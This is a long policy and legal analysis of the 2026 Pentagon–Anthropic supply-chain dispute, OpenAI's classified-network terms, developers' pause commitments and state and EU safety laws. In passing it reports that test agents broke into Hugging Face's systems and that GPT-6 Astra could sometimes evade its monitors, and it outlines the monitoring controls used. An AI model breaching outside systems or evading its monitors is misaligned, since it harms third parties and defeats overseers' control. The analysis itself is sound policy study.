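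Hegseth argued mainly that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools. In his 27 February post, he demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. He made no exception for a company that wanted to keep a narrow limit for reliability reasons.

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March treated this disagreement as a security risk. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He said it rose again when Anthropic claimed a role in approving operations, became hostile through the press, and questioned a use of its technology that its terms permitted.

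Anthropic's supposed approval role came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. The court described this as an offer to relax the usage policy. Michael's worry was still reasonable, since an officer who needs permission during an operation has to plan for a refusal. But the department could have avoided the problem by rejecting the proposal or buying from another company.

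### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The department relied on two supply-chain laws, which led to two cases. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the other (Anthropic 2026).

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on the department's sensitive information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
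| Early ruling | Judge blocked the government's measures in late March | Court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

The early rulings diverged. In California, the judge's order stopped the government from following through while the lawsuit proceeded, and the administration appealed, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The D.C. Circuit declined to stay the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges wrote that a refusal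 by Anthropic had prompted the designation, according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

In August, the California court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising its views. It also found that the government had denied the company a fair process, and that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and violated the supply-chain law. The judge stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. The ruling therefore protects Anthropic from punishment for its position but does not entitle it to have its two restrictions in a Pentagon contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

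The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the security argument. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department unhappy with a model could simply decline to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The majority did not think this was enough. Judge Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented.

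The two decisions conflict less on the facts than they appear to. The California court emphasised that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. But a developer can still build unwanted behaviour into the next model before delivery, which is the danger the word "design" suggests. The government's testers might detect such behaviour, but nobody can fully inspect a large model. The courts differed over whether the department had good reason to expect Anthropic to do this. The California judge found no articulable basis for believing it would.

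The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by 10 September, Michael said the transition of classified systems was about 90% complete. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

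### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, as an update to its 2025 award. When it announced the deal the next day, OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the agreement to all AI companies.

The agreement forbids domestic mass surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, and OpenAI repeated these three restrictions in July. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. Either the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had rejected from Anthropic, or the restrictions are weaker than their short descriptions suggest.

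The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) takes the second view, concluding that the drafting still allows any use the government considers legal. Hegseth's January memorandum supports this, because it required any-lawful-use language in every AI contract. For instance, a clause that banned only unlawful surveillance would comply with the memorandum and still fit a loose description of OpenAI's first restriction. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects all three restrictions, but that does not show how much they add to existing law. OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on domestic surveillance in March.

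OpenAI has also described technical terms, under which it delivers its models only through the cloud, keeps its own safeguards in place and involves staff with security clearances. Cloud delivery means the military does not install the models on drones or other equipment in the field. It does not guarantee that OpenAI can see how people use the models, since Claude Gov also ran on cloud systems that its developer could not see into.

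The role of the cleared staff is unclear. The February contract document provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, and allows them to be deployed to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. Engineers there would learn far more about actual use than Anthropic could from outside. But helping a customer use a model is a different job from checking for misuse, and an engineer embedded in a command might find it awkward to do both. A section headed "System Oversight" might assign the job of checking for misuse to someone, but the government redacted all of it.

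### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One document released to The Intercept concerns a framework safeguard. It states that OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for the department, designed for national security and with "minimal refusal rates". The document is a version of an update to the 2025 award, and a separate document shows that both sides signed an update with the same number on 6 February.

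OpenAI says that the department proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not include it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not the final text. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

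The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. But both parties now deny that they agreed to the wording, and the office that released the files could plausibly have made a mistake. The denials are probably accurate, but OpenAI's own explanation is that the department asked for such a model.

That request went beyond permission to use a model for lawful purposes. Refusals are one of the safeguards OpenAI can rely on for a model at its High level, so a promise to minimise them would have affected its Safeguards Report as well as its usage rules. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards on the model. It could also have meant fewer refusals of ordinary military questions, with the blocks on biological weapons intact. The 27 February update has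 a Mission Models section under the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

### Google and xAI

Less is public about the terms on which Google and xAI supply models for classified work. According to Biddle, the released documents on their 2025 awards contain no section on system oversight. OpenAI's documents do, but the section appears in its update for classified networks, so the contrast may be misleading. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce equivalent documents from the other companies.

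In May 2026, the department issued new contracts for use on its Impact Level 6 and 7 systems, which can hold classified information. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier that year, won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts, though it was unclear which products the new contracts covered. By September, xAI's Grok was in use on Maven, the military analysis system built by Palantir. Michael told reporters that personnel there found it much faster than ChatGPT or Claude.

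Both companies have probably accepted an any-lawful-use clause. Hegseth's memorandum required one, and at the February meeting he told Anthropic that many of the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns. He was pressing for a concession at the time, so his remark does not prove that those vendors had no restrictions.

### Whether anyone invoked a safety framework

The California court described the negotiations in detail without mentioning capability thresholds, safety levels or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful uses. On this evidence, the dispute was entirely about permitted uses.

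Of Anthropic's arguments, the one about autonomous weapons came closest to being based on its safety framework. Amodei claimed that a model might behave unreliably where mistakes kill people, and the framework's entry on misalignment also covers how heavily people rely on a system. But an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people even if the model isn't pursuing harmful aims of its own, and Anthropic did not need to prove a catastrophic risk to justify a term in its usage policy.

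The department had few framework safeguards to object to. Anthropic did not require biological classifiers for Claude Gov, the monitoring tool on the department's systems could not block anything, and offensive hacking was already permitted. The any-lawful-use clause did not require Anthropic to remove security controls or stop testing its models, demands that would have conflicted with its framework.

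Events after the designation also suggest that the dispute was not about dangerous capabilities. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking skills, then gave government partners access. The government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos when the court ruled in August. Anthropic was willing to share its most dangerous model with agencies while suing the government over two uses that even a weaker model could serve.

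### Version 3.0 on the day of the ultimatum

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei the deadline. The new version removed the rule on third-party environments and the test of equivalent assurance for trusted users, both of which would have mattered for a model on a classified network. A reader could suspect that Anthropic made these changes to make a deal easier.

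Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its announcement of the new version. It gave three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

The timing is weak evidence of a connection between the dispute and the new policy. Anthropic could hardly have rewritten the whole policy in response to a threat it received that day, although it had been negotiating with the department for months. The content of the dispute is better evidence against a connection. The department was demanding changes to contractual limits on use, which the new policy did not offer, and Anthropic rejected the demand two days after publishing the policy.

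### Which terms do the work of a framework

The table sorts the known terms by their effect. OpenAI's technical terms rest on its own descriptions, so their exact wording may be narrower.

| Term | Company | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans, or no mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic until its exclusion; OpenAI | Limits purposes |
| No lethal autonomous warfare, or no directing of autonomous weapons | Anthropic until its exclusion; OpenAI | Limits purposes |
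| No high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI | Limits purposes, and incidentally limits reliance on the model |
| Any lawful use | Required in all the department's AI contracts since January 2026 | Removes limits on purposes |
| Delivery only through the cloud | OpenAI | Does part of a framework's work, by limiting where the model runs |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay in place | OpenAI | Does a framework's work, if the safeguards cover severe misuse and misalignment |
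| Cleared staff | OpenAI | Does a framework's work only if they monitor use |
| "System Oversight" | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Testing and refinement of Mission Models | OpenAI | Testing would support a framework; reducing refusals could weaken one |
| Information sharing | All four companies | Could supply evidence for risk assessments |

The limits on purposes depend heavily on trust. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's restrictions as purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them. According to Biddle, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

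An any-lawful-use clause could also conflict with safeguards that apply whatever the user's purpose. Suppose a military laboratory studying defences against a pathogen asks a lawful but dangerous question, and the developer's classifier blocks the answer. The developer would be in breach if the clause requires it to supply the department with a model that will perform every lawful task, but not if the clause only permits the laboratory to ask.

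The first reading suits an ordinary licence better, since permission to use a product doesn't usually guarantee what the product will do. The department has sometimes wanted more than permission. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access", and the draft for OpenAI called for a model that seldom refuses. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning adds to the pressure on developers, because a refusal trained into a model for safety is also a design feature that can stop it from performing an authorised function. Anthropic's case involved a long public quarrel, so the ruling does not make every such refusal a supply-chain risk. A developer would still be safer if its contract named the safeguards it intends to keep and stated that the right to any lawful use does not override them.

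## Pause commitments when a government demands or forbids release

A government may be able to order a developer to supply a model, or to keep one off the market, without negotiating contract terms. An order to withhold a model rarely conflicts with a safety framework, because no framework contains a promise to release anything. But an order to supply one can conflict directly, since developers have promised not to deploy some models, and sometimes not to keep developing them, until safeguards are ready.

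### What each developer has promised not to do

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained the strictest promise. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place, it first had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it had to withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if the missing protection was security. It also had to pause training of any comparable or stronger model until it could secure the weights.

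Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

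Both duties apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can automate AI research. A model that could design a new pathogen would not trigger either duty unless it could also automate AI research. In all other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", a possibility it spelled out in an April 2026 amendment.

In addition to its rules on safeguards for High and Critical models, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt therefore ends when OpenAI has written these specifications. OpenAI also says in its compliance document that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

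Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its Critical Capability Levels. Google and xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks no mitigation can fix. That promise is narrower than a duty to pause, because it doesn't cover models whose safeguards are just not ready yet.

| Text | Trigger | Promise | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
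| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required protections are missing | Withdraw the model; pause training of comparable models | Protections are in place |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Model can automate AI research, and Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and deployment | Strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Model can automate AI research, and all such competitors are demonstrably safe | Delay development and deployment | Anthropic matches their protections |
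| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High level | No deployment | Safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical level | Halt further development | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Level | No release without a safety case | Google DeepMind accepts the safety case |

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework appears to have a clause about government orders. The nearest passage in OpenAI's framework lists "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the factors the company considers when deciding which dangers to track. Anthropic's policy mentions legal obligations mainly as a reason for redacting reports. So neither company has a written exception for handing over an unfinished model under a government order, and neither has promised to resist such an order.

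An order to one company could also loosen another's commitments. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected system, with no exception for a rival that was compelled to release it. However, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, which would be difficult if the release were classified. Anthropic likewise must match careful competitors only while all of them are careful.

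### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's halt clause has had one real test, in August 2026, with no known government order demanding or forbidding release. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

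Whether Astra met the definition was partly a judgement call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

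Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the Critical definition concerns hardened systems, a company looking for a way around its halt clause could have cited that result, but OpenAI still rated Astra Critical.

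OpenAI then did less than the clause required. On 7 August, it paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI, staff still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems as of 18 August, and were giving priority to safety and alignment work.

The two-week training pause is weaker evidence for the clause than it seems. Fortune (2026) linked it to the framework's commitment and reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. But OpenAI later described the pause as a response to an incident that did not involve Astra. Agents running a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI stopped some training to strengthen its infrastructure. OpenAI might well have paused that training even if Astra had been no better at hacking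 than its predecessor.

OpenAI followed the purpose of the clause better than its wording, though it has a partial defence on the wording. By 28 August it had put new safety and security requirements in place and restarted its largest run, and until 1 September it had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it arguably had a standard before the clause formally applied. But the framework also calls for additional safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and the company's compliance document describes treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

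Under the new requirements, detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

Test results supported such caution during development. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems. Astra broke 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, although it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The company's leadership still judged the safeguards sufficient for public release on 3 September.

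The halt clause remains in the 2025 text, but OpenAI's practice has changed. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this official. If OpenAI adopts that approach, a written argument for each run would replace a general stop at a threshold. That is more practical, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when the company had broken its promise.

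### Forcing a developer to supply a model

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court ruled on whether the act would have allowed it.

Section 101 of the 1950 act lets the president require a company to accept orders that serve national defence and to fill them before its other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A separate provision protects companies from liability for what they do to comply.

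Section 101's reach depends on what the government demands. Priority for an existing product is the easiest demand to justify. During a war, for example, the Pentagon could require Anthropic to give it computing capacity for the ordinary commercial Claude ahead of private customers. The section was written for demands of this kind.

An order to remove the usage restrictions from the same model, which was closest to Hegseth's demand, is more open to dispute. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order from a buyer who won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the restrictions are negotiable and don't count as a regular term, because Anthropic routinely rewrites the policy for selected agencies.

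The government would find it hardest to defend a demand for a new version retrained to refuse nothing. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic sells no such model. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump used the act to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist company, and the order never led to a court ruling on whether a supplier can refuse to make something new. The government could also argue that Anthropic already retrains models to refuse less, as Claude Gov shows, but removing every refusal would go much further.

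In that case, a developer could raise two broader objections. The first is that an order to change how its model answers compels speech, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. The second is that a power to redesign AI systems is too important for a court to infer from general language about priorities and allocation. The second seems stronger because it does not depend on treating a model as a speaker. Neither would help much against an order to supply a finished model as is.

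The wording of section 101 also excludes employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to do the retraining but could not use that section to stop the engineers from resigning.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest use of compulsion so far restricted access to models rather than demanding their release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control rules. Anthropic had to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

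CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the government did not order a general shutdown and that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all customers to be sure of complying. Companies that serve the general public seldom know their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

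Anthropic could obey the order without breaking its safety framework, which never required it to keep a model on sale. But such an order can weaken a framework indirectly. If foreign employees lose access to a model, the company may lose some of the people who test and monitor it. Also, if the government barred the public from using a model while agencies kept using it, Anthropic might not have to include that model in a Risk Report dated during the ban.

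The order did not bar American officials from using the models, but Anthropic shut them off for all customers. DiMolfetta reported on 24 June that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5, which suggests that some staff there had still been using it after the public lost access, and perhaps that others continued to. The report also shows that government agencies were not guaranteed access. The order did not name the earlier Mythos Preview, which government partners had used since April, or Claude Gov, which Anthropic cannot switch off remotely.

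### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary system for early access

Two weeks later, OpenAI faced pressure to hold back a model. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The models were public by August. It is unclear how many of the first users were government agencies.

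OpenAI's framework did not require this restriction. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for hacking, and the framework permits release at that level once safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI restricted the model at the government's request, without a published legal order.

The pressure on both companies followed a 2 June executive order that was meant to be much gentler. The order was narrower than many in Washington had expected, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws.

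Just Security pointed out that the order expressly creates no licensing scheme and cites no statute that would support one. It argued that courts would quickly block any licensing imposed without such a statute. That is probably right about a formal scheme, but courts can block a restriction only if someone challenges it. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it had just seen the government use export controls, an existing legal power, to take a competitor's best models off the market. A company in that position has a strong reason to accept an informal request.

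Several critiques, including Lawfare's and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concluded that the voluntary system had become a licensing system in practice. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals in June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Such opacity matters for safety frameworks too, because a developer that doesn't know what the government tests for cannot tell whether passing its review is good evidence that a model is safe.

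Early access also means officials may receive a model before its safeguards are finished. This can be deliberate when the purpose is testing. Before Astra's release, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version without the usual refusals on biology so that it could measure what the model could do. Giving a government laboratory the same access for testing is better classed as safety assessment than as deployment. That changes if officials use the early copy for their own operations. OpenAI would then have an external user for a model whose safeguards it had not yet judged sufficient, and its framework does not state where testing ends.

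### An order for a model with unfinished safeguards

Suppose a developer has trained a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. The model refuses most dangerous requests, but the system meant to stop it from taking unauthorised actions does not yet work on classified networks. The Pentagon places a priority order under the Defense Production Act for delivery in ten days.

If the developer were OpenAI, its framework would forbid the delivery. Trusting the military would not change this, because the missing safeguard protects against the model itself. The Safety Advisory Group could not honestly find the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership could reject the group's advice, but the legal order would not make the safeguard less necessary.

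Anthropic's current policy would give the company more discretion. Neither duty to delay would apply unless the model could also automate AI research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to decide whether to hand over the model. Version 2.2 might have been no clearer, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. If the dangerous ability had been in biology, version 2.2 would have required the company to use equivalent interim protections or not deploy the model.

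If a model had reached Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks, the company would need a safety case explaining why the missing monitoring did not matter, even if it treated the delivery as a small private release.

A company's voluntary policy is not a defence against a valid federal order, which would normally also override a state law requiring the company to follow that policy. A court could block an order that went beyond the act, but the developer might have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order. The protection from liability would make it easier to comply, because customers or investors who had relied on the framework probably could not claim damages.

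The developer could still argue for a later delivery date. The Commerce Department's rules forbid a supplier to accept a delivery date it cannot meet, and require it to offer the earliest date it can. The developer could say that its product is the model together with its safeguards, and that this product will not be ready for another two months. The Pentagon would answer that the weights are finished and that it ordered only those. A contract or price list that had always described the safeguards as part of the product would help the developer, much as it would in a dispute over lawful use.

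The developer could also offer a less capable model in the meantime, or propose a small installation with no outside connections and its own cleared engineers on site, which would reduce the danger from unauthorised actions even without the missing software. If Anthropic had to deliver anyway, its policy would require it to report a noteworthy departure from the protections in its last Risk Report, though it could redact the details. OpenAI has no equally clear duty to disclose such a departure unless it counts the delivery as a major deployment.

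All of these options are weaker once the weights exist. If a developer promises only not to deploy a model, it still has the finished model on its servers, and the government can order its delivery. Promising not to train the model is safer because there is then nothing to deliver, and section 101 is much less suited to forcing a company to create a model than to moving an agency to the front of the queue. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is therefore more useful against this kind of order than its rules on release, but only if the company stops before it has a working model. With Astra, OpenAI's first warning came when the model could already break into well-defended systems.

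## National-security exclusions in laws built on the frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the frameworks' promises into legal duties, which developers cannot rewrite as they can their own frameworks. Each makes some allowance for national security. The California and New York laws cover government models but exclude risks from lawful federal activity. The EU law excludes military AI systems, but the exclusion does not mention the models inside them.

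These exclusions now affect more companies than when the Pentagon made its first four awards. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### California's framework duty

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a lightly fine-tuned government version of a frontier model is also a frontier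 model.

Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition covers providing a model to an intelligence agency, because the agency is a third party and access need not be public. The word "publicly" in Anthropic's policy leaves that case in doubt. The act's definition excludes models provided mainly for development or evaluation, so giving a model to a government laboratory for testing before release does not count as deployment.

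By the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its website that covers the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Anthropic would have to publish such a report for a new version of Claude Gov if it had substantially modified the model. However, the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as a substantial modification, so Anthropic has some control over whether training a model to refuse less would qualify. The report might also omit a usage-policy exception for one agency because the exception is not generally applicable.

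OpenAI's compliance document uses the act's definition of a frontier model. That definition has no exclusion for government use, so OpenAI could not rely on it to treat a classified model as outside the document.

### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

California placed its exclusion in the definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". To count, a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

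The exclusion removes lawful activity by the US federal government as a source of risk, but leaves the model and the customer within the act. A developer would still have to consider whether foreign spies could steal an agency's copy of the weights and use it to make a weapon, but not whether a lawful federal cyberattack might kill 50 people. Unlawful federal activity still counts. So does the work of a state police force or a British intelligence agency, because neither is part of the US federal government.

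It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers misalignment. On the better reading, the exclusion depends on who or what committed the harmful act, so it would not cover a model's escape from an agency's network, which is not an activity of the government. The developer could argue that the risk came from the agency's lawful decision to run the model there. But nearly every danger of a government deployment begins with a lawful decision to install something, so that argument would exclude nearly all of them.

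The developer also has to judge lawfulness in advance, often without knowing which operations the agency plans. A court may not rule on a secret programme until years later, if at all. Developers will probably presume that federal customers obey the law, which makes the exclusion wider in practice than its wording suggests.

### Enforcing a framework that the developer wrote

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. This lets someone outside the company enforce its promises. But the maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.5% of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine to a company that values its defence work.

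The act also sets no minimum level of safety. The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights. A framework that openly relied on the customer's own controls for classified deployments might satisfy that requirement, and the developer would then have made no stricter commitment that it could violate. The developer may also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.

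It is not entirely clear which document the penalty applies to. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the ones they wrote for legal compliance, but the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework also qualify. The companies have the better argument, because the act requires them to publish and follow "a" framework and they can point to the one they published to comply. If they are right, a developer could break a voluntary promise about a government model without facing a penalty under this provision.

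A separate rule forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not mislead the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models predates the act, but a similar statement made today would be subject to the first rule if it concerned catastrophic risk.

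### Contracts and secrets under SB 53

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The act does not define a strict conflict, but the natural meaning is that the developer cannot obey both the act and the contract. A clause that forbade the developer to reveal a model's existence would prevent it from publishing a transparency report, but a clause allowing any lawful use of the model would not.

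Contract terms can also weaken the duty to follow the framework. If a developer's framework promises biology classifiers on every frontier model and an agency's contract requires their removal, keeping that promise would strictly conflict with the contract, so the act would not require the developer to keep it for that model. The two parties could in effect agree to suspend a state law, in a document the public may never see. The clause covers only contracts with the developer itself, so if an agency buys the model through Amazon or Palantir, a secrecy term in the reseller's contract would not have the same effect.

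A developer may redact published documents under the act to protect US national security or comply with federal law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The redaction clause does not cover incident reports, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. A developer still could not lawfully send classified details to officials who lack clearances. Because the act yields to federal law, the developer would presumably send whatever unclassified account it could.

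The act also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they raise concerns. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague, so an engineer with a security clearance could go to a federal inspector general without giving secrets to the state. But this protection uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and is also subject to the clause on federal contracts.

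### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act has been enacted and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction rule and the same definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk as California's law, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. A developer that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

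New York is stricter in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, highlights this difference. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's act also has no clause that yields to federal contracts. Valid federal law would still override the act, but a developer could not avoid a duty just by citing a contract term.

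The act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model built in San Francisco for a classified data centre in Virginia could fall outside it, although a developer with researchers in New York might struggle to claim that exemption. The act also limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a developer under it.

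### Systems and models under the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act (2024) excludes AI systems that are on the market, in service or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private contractor carries out the activity. The article also protects member states' competence over national security.

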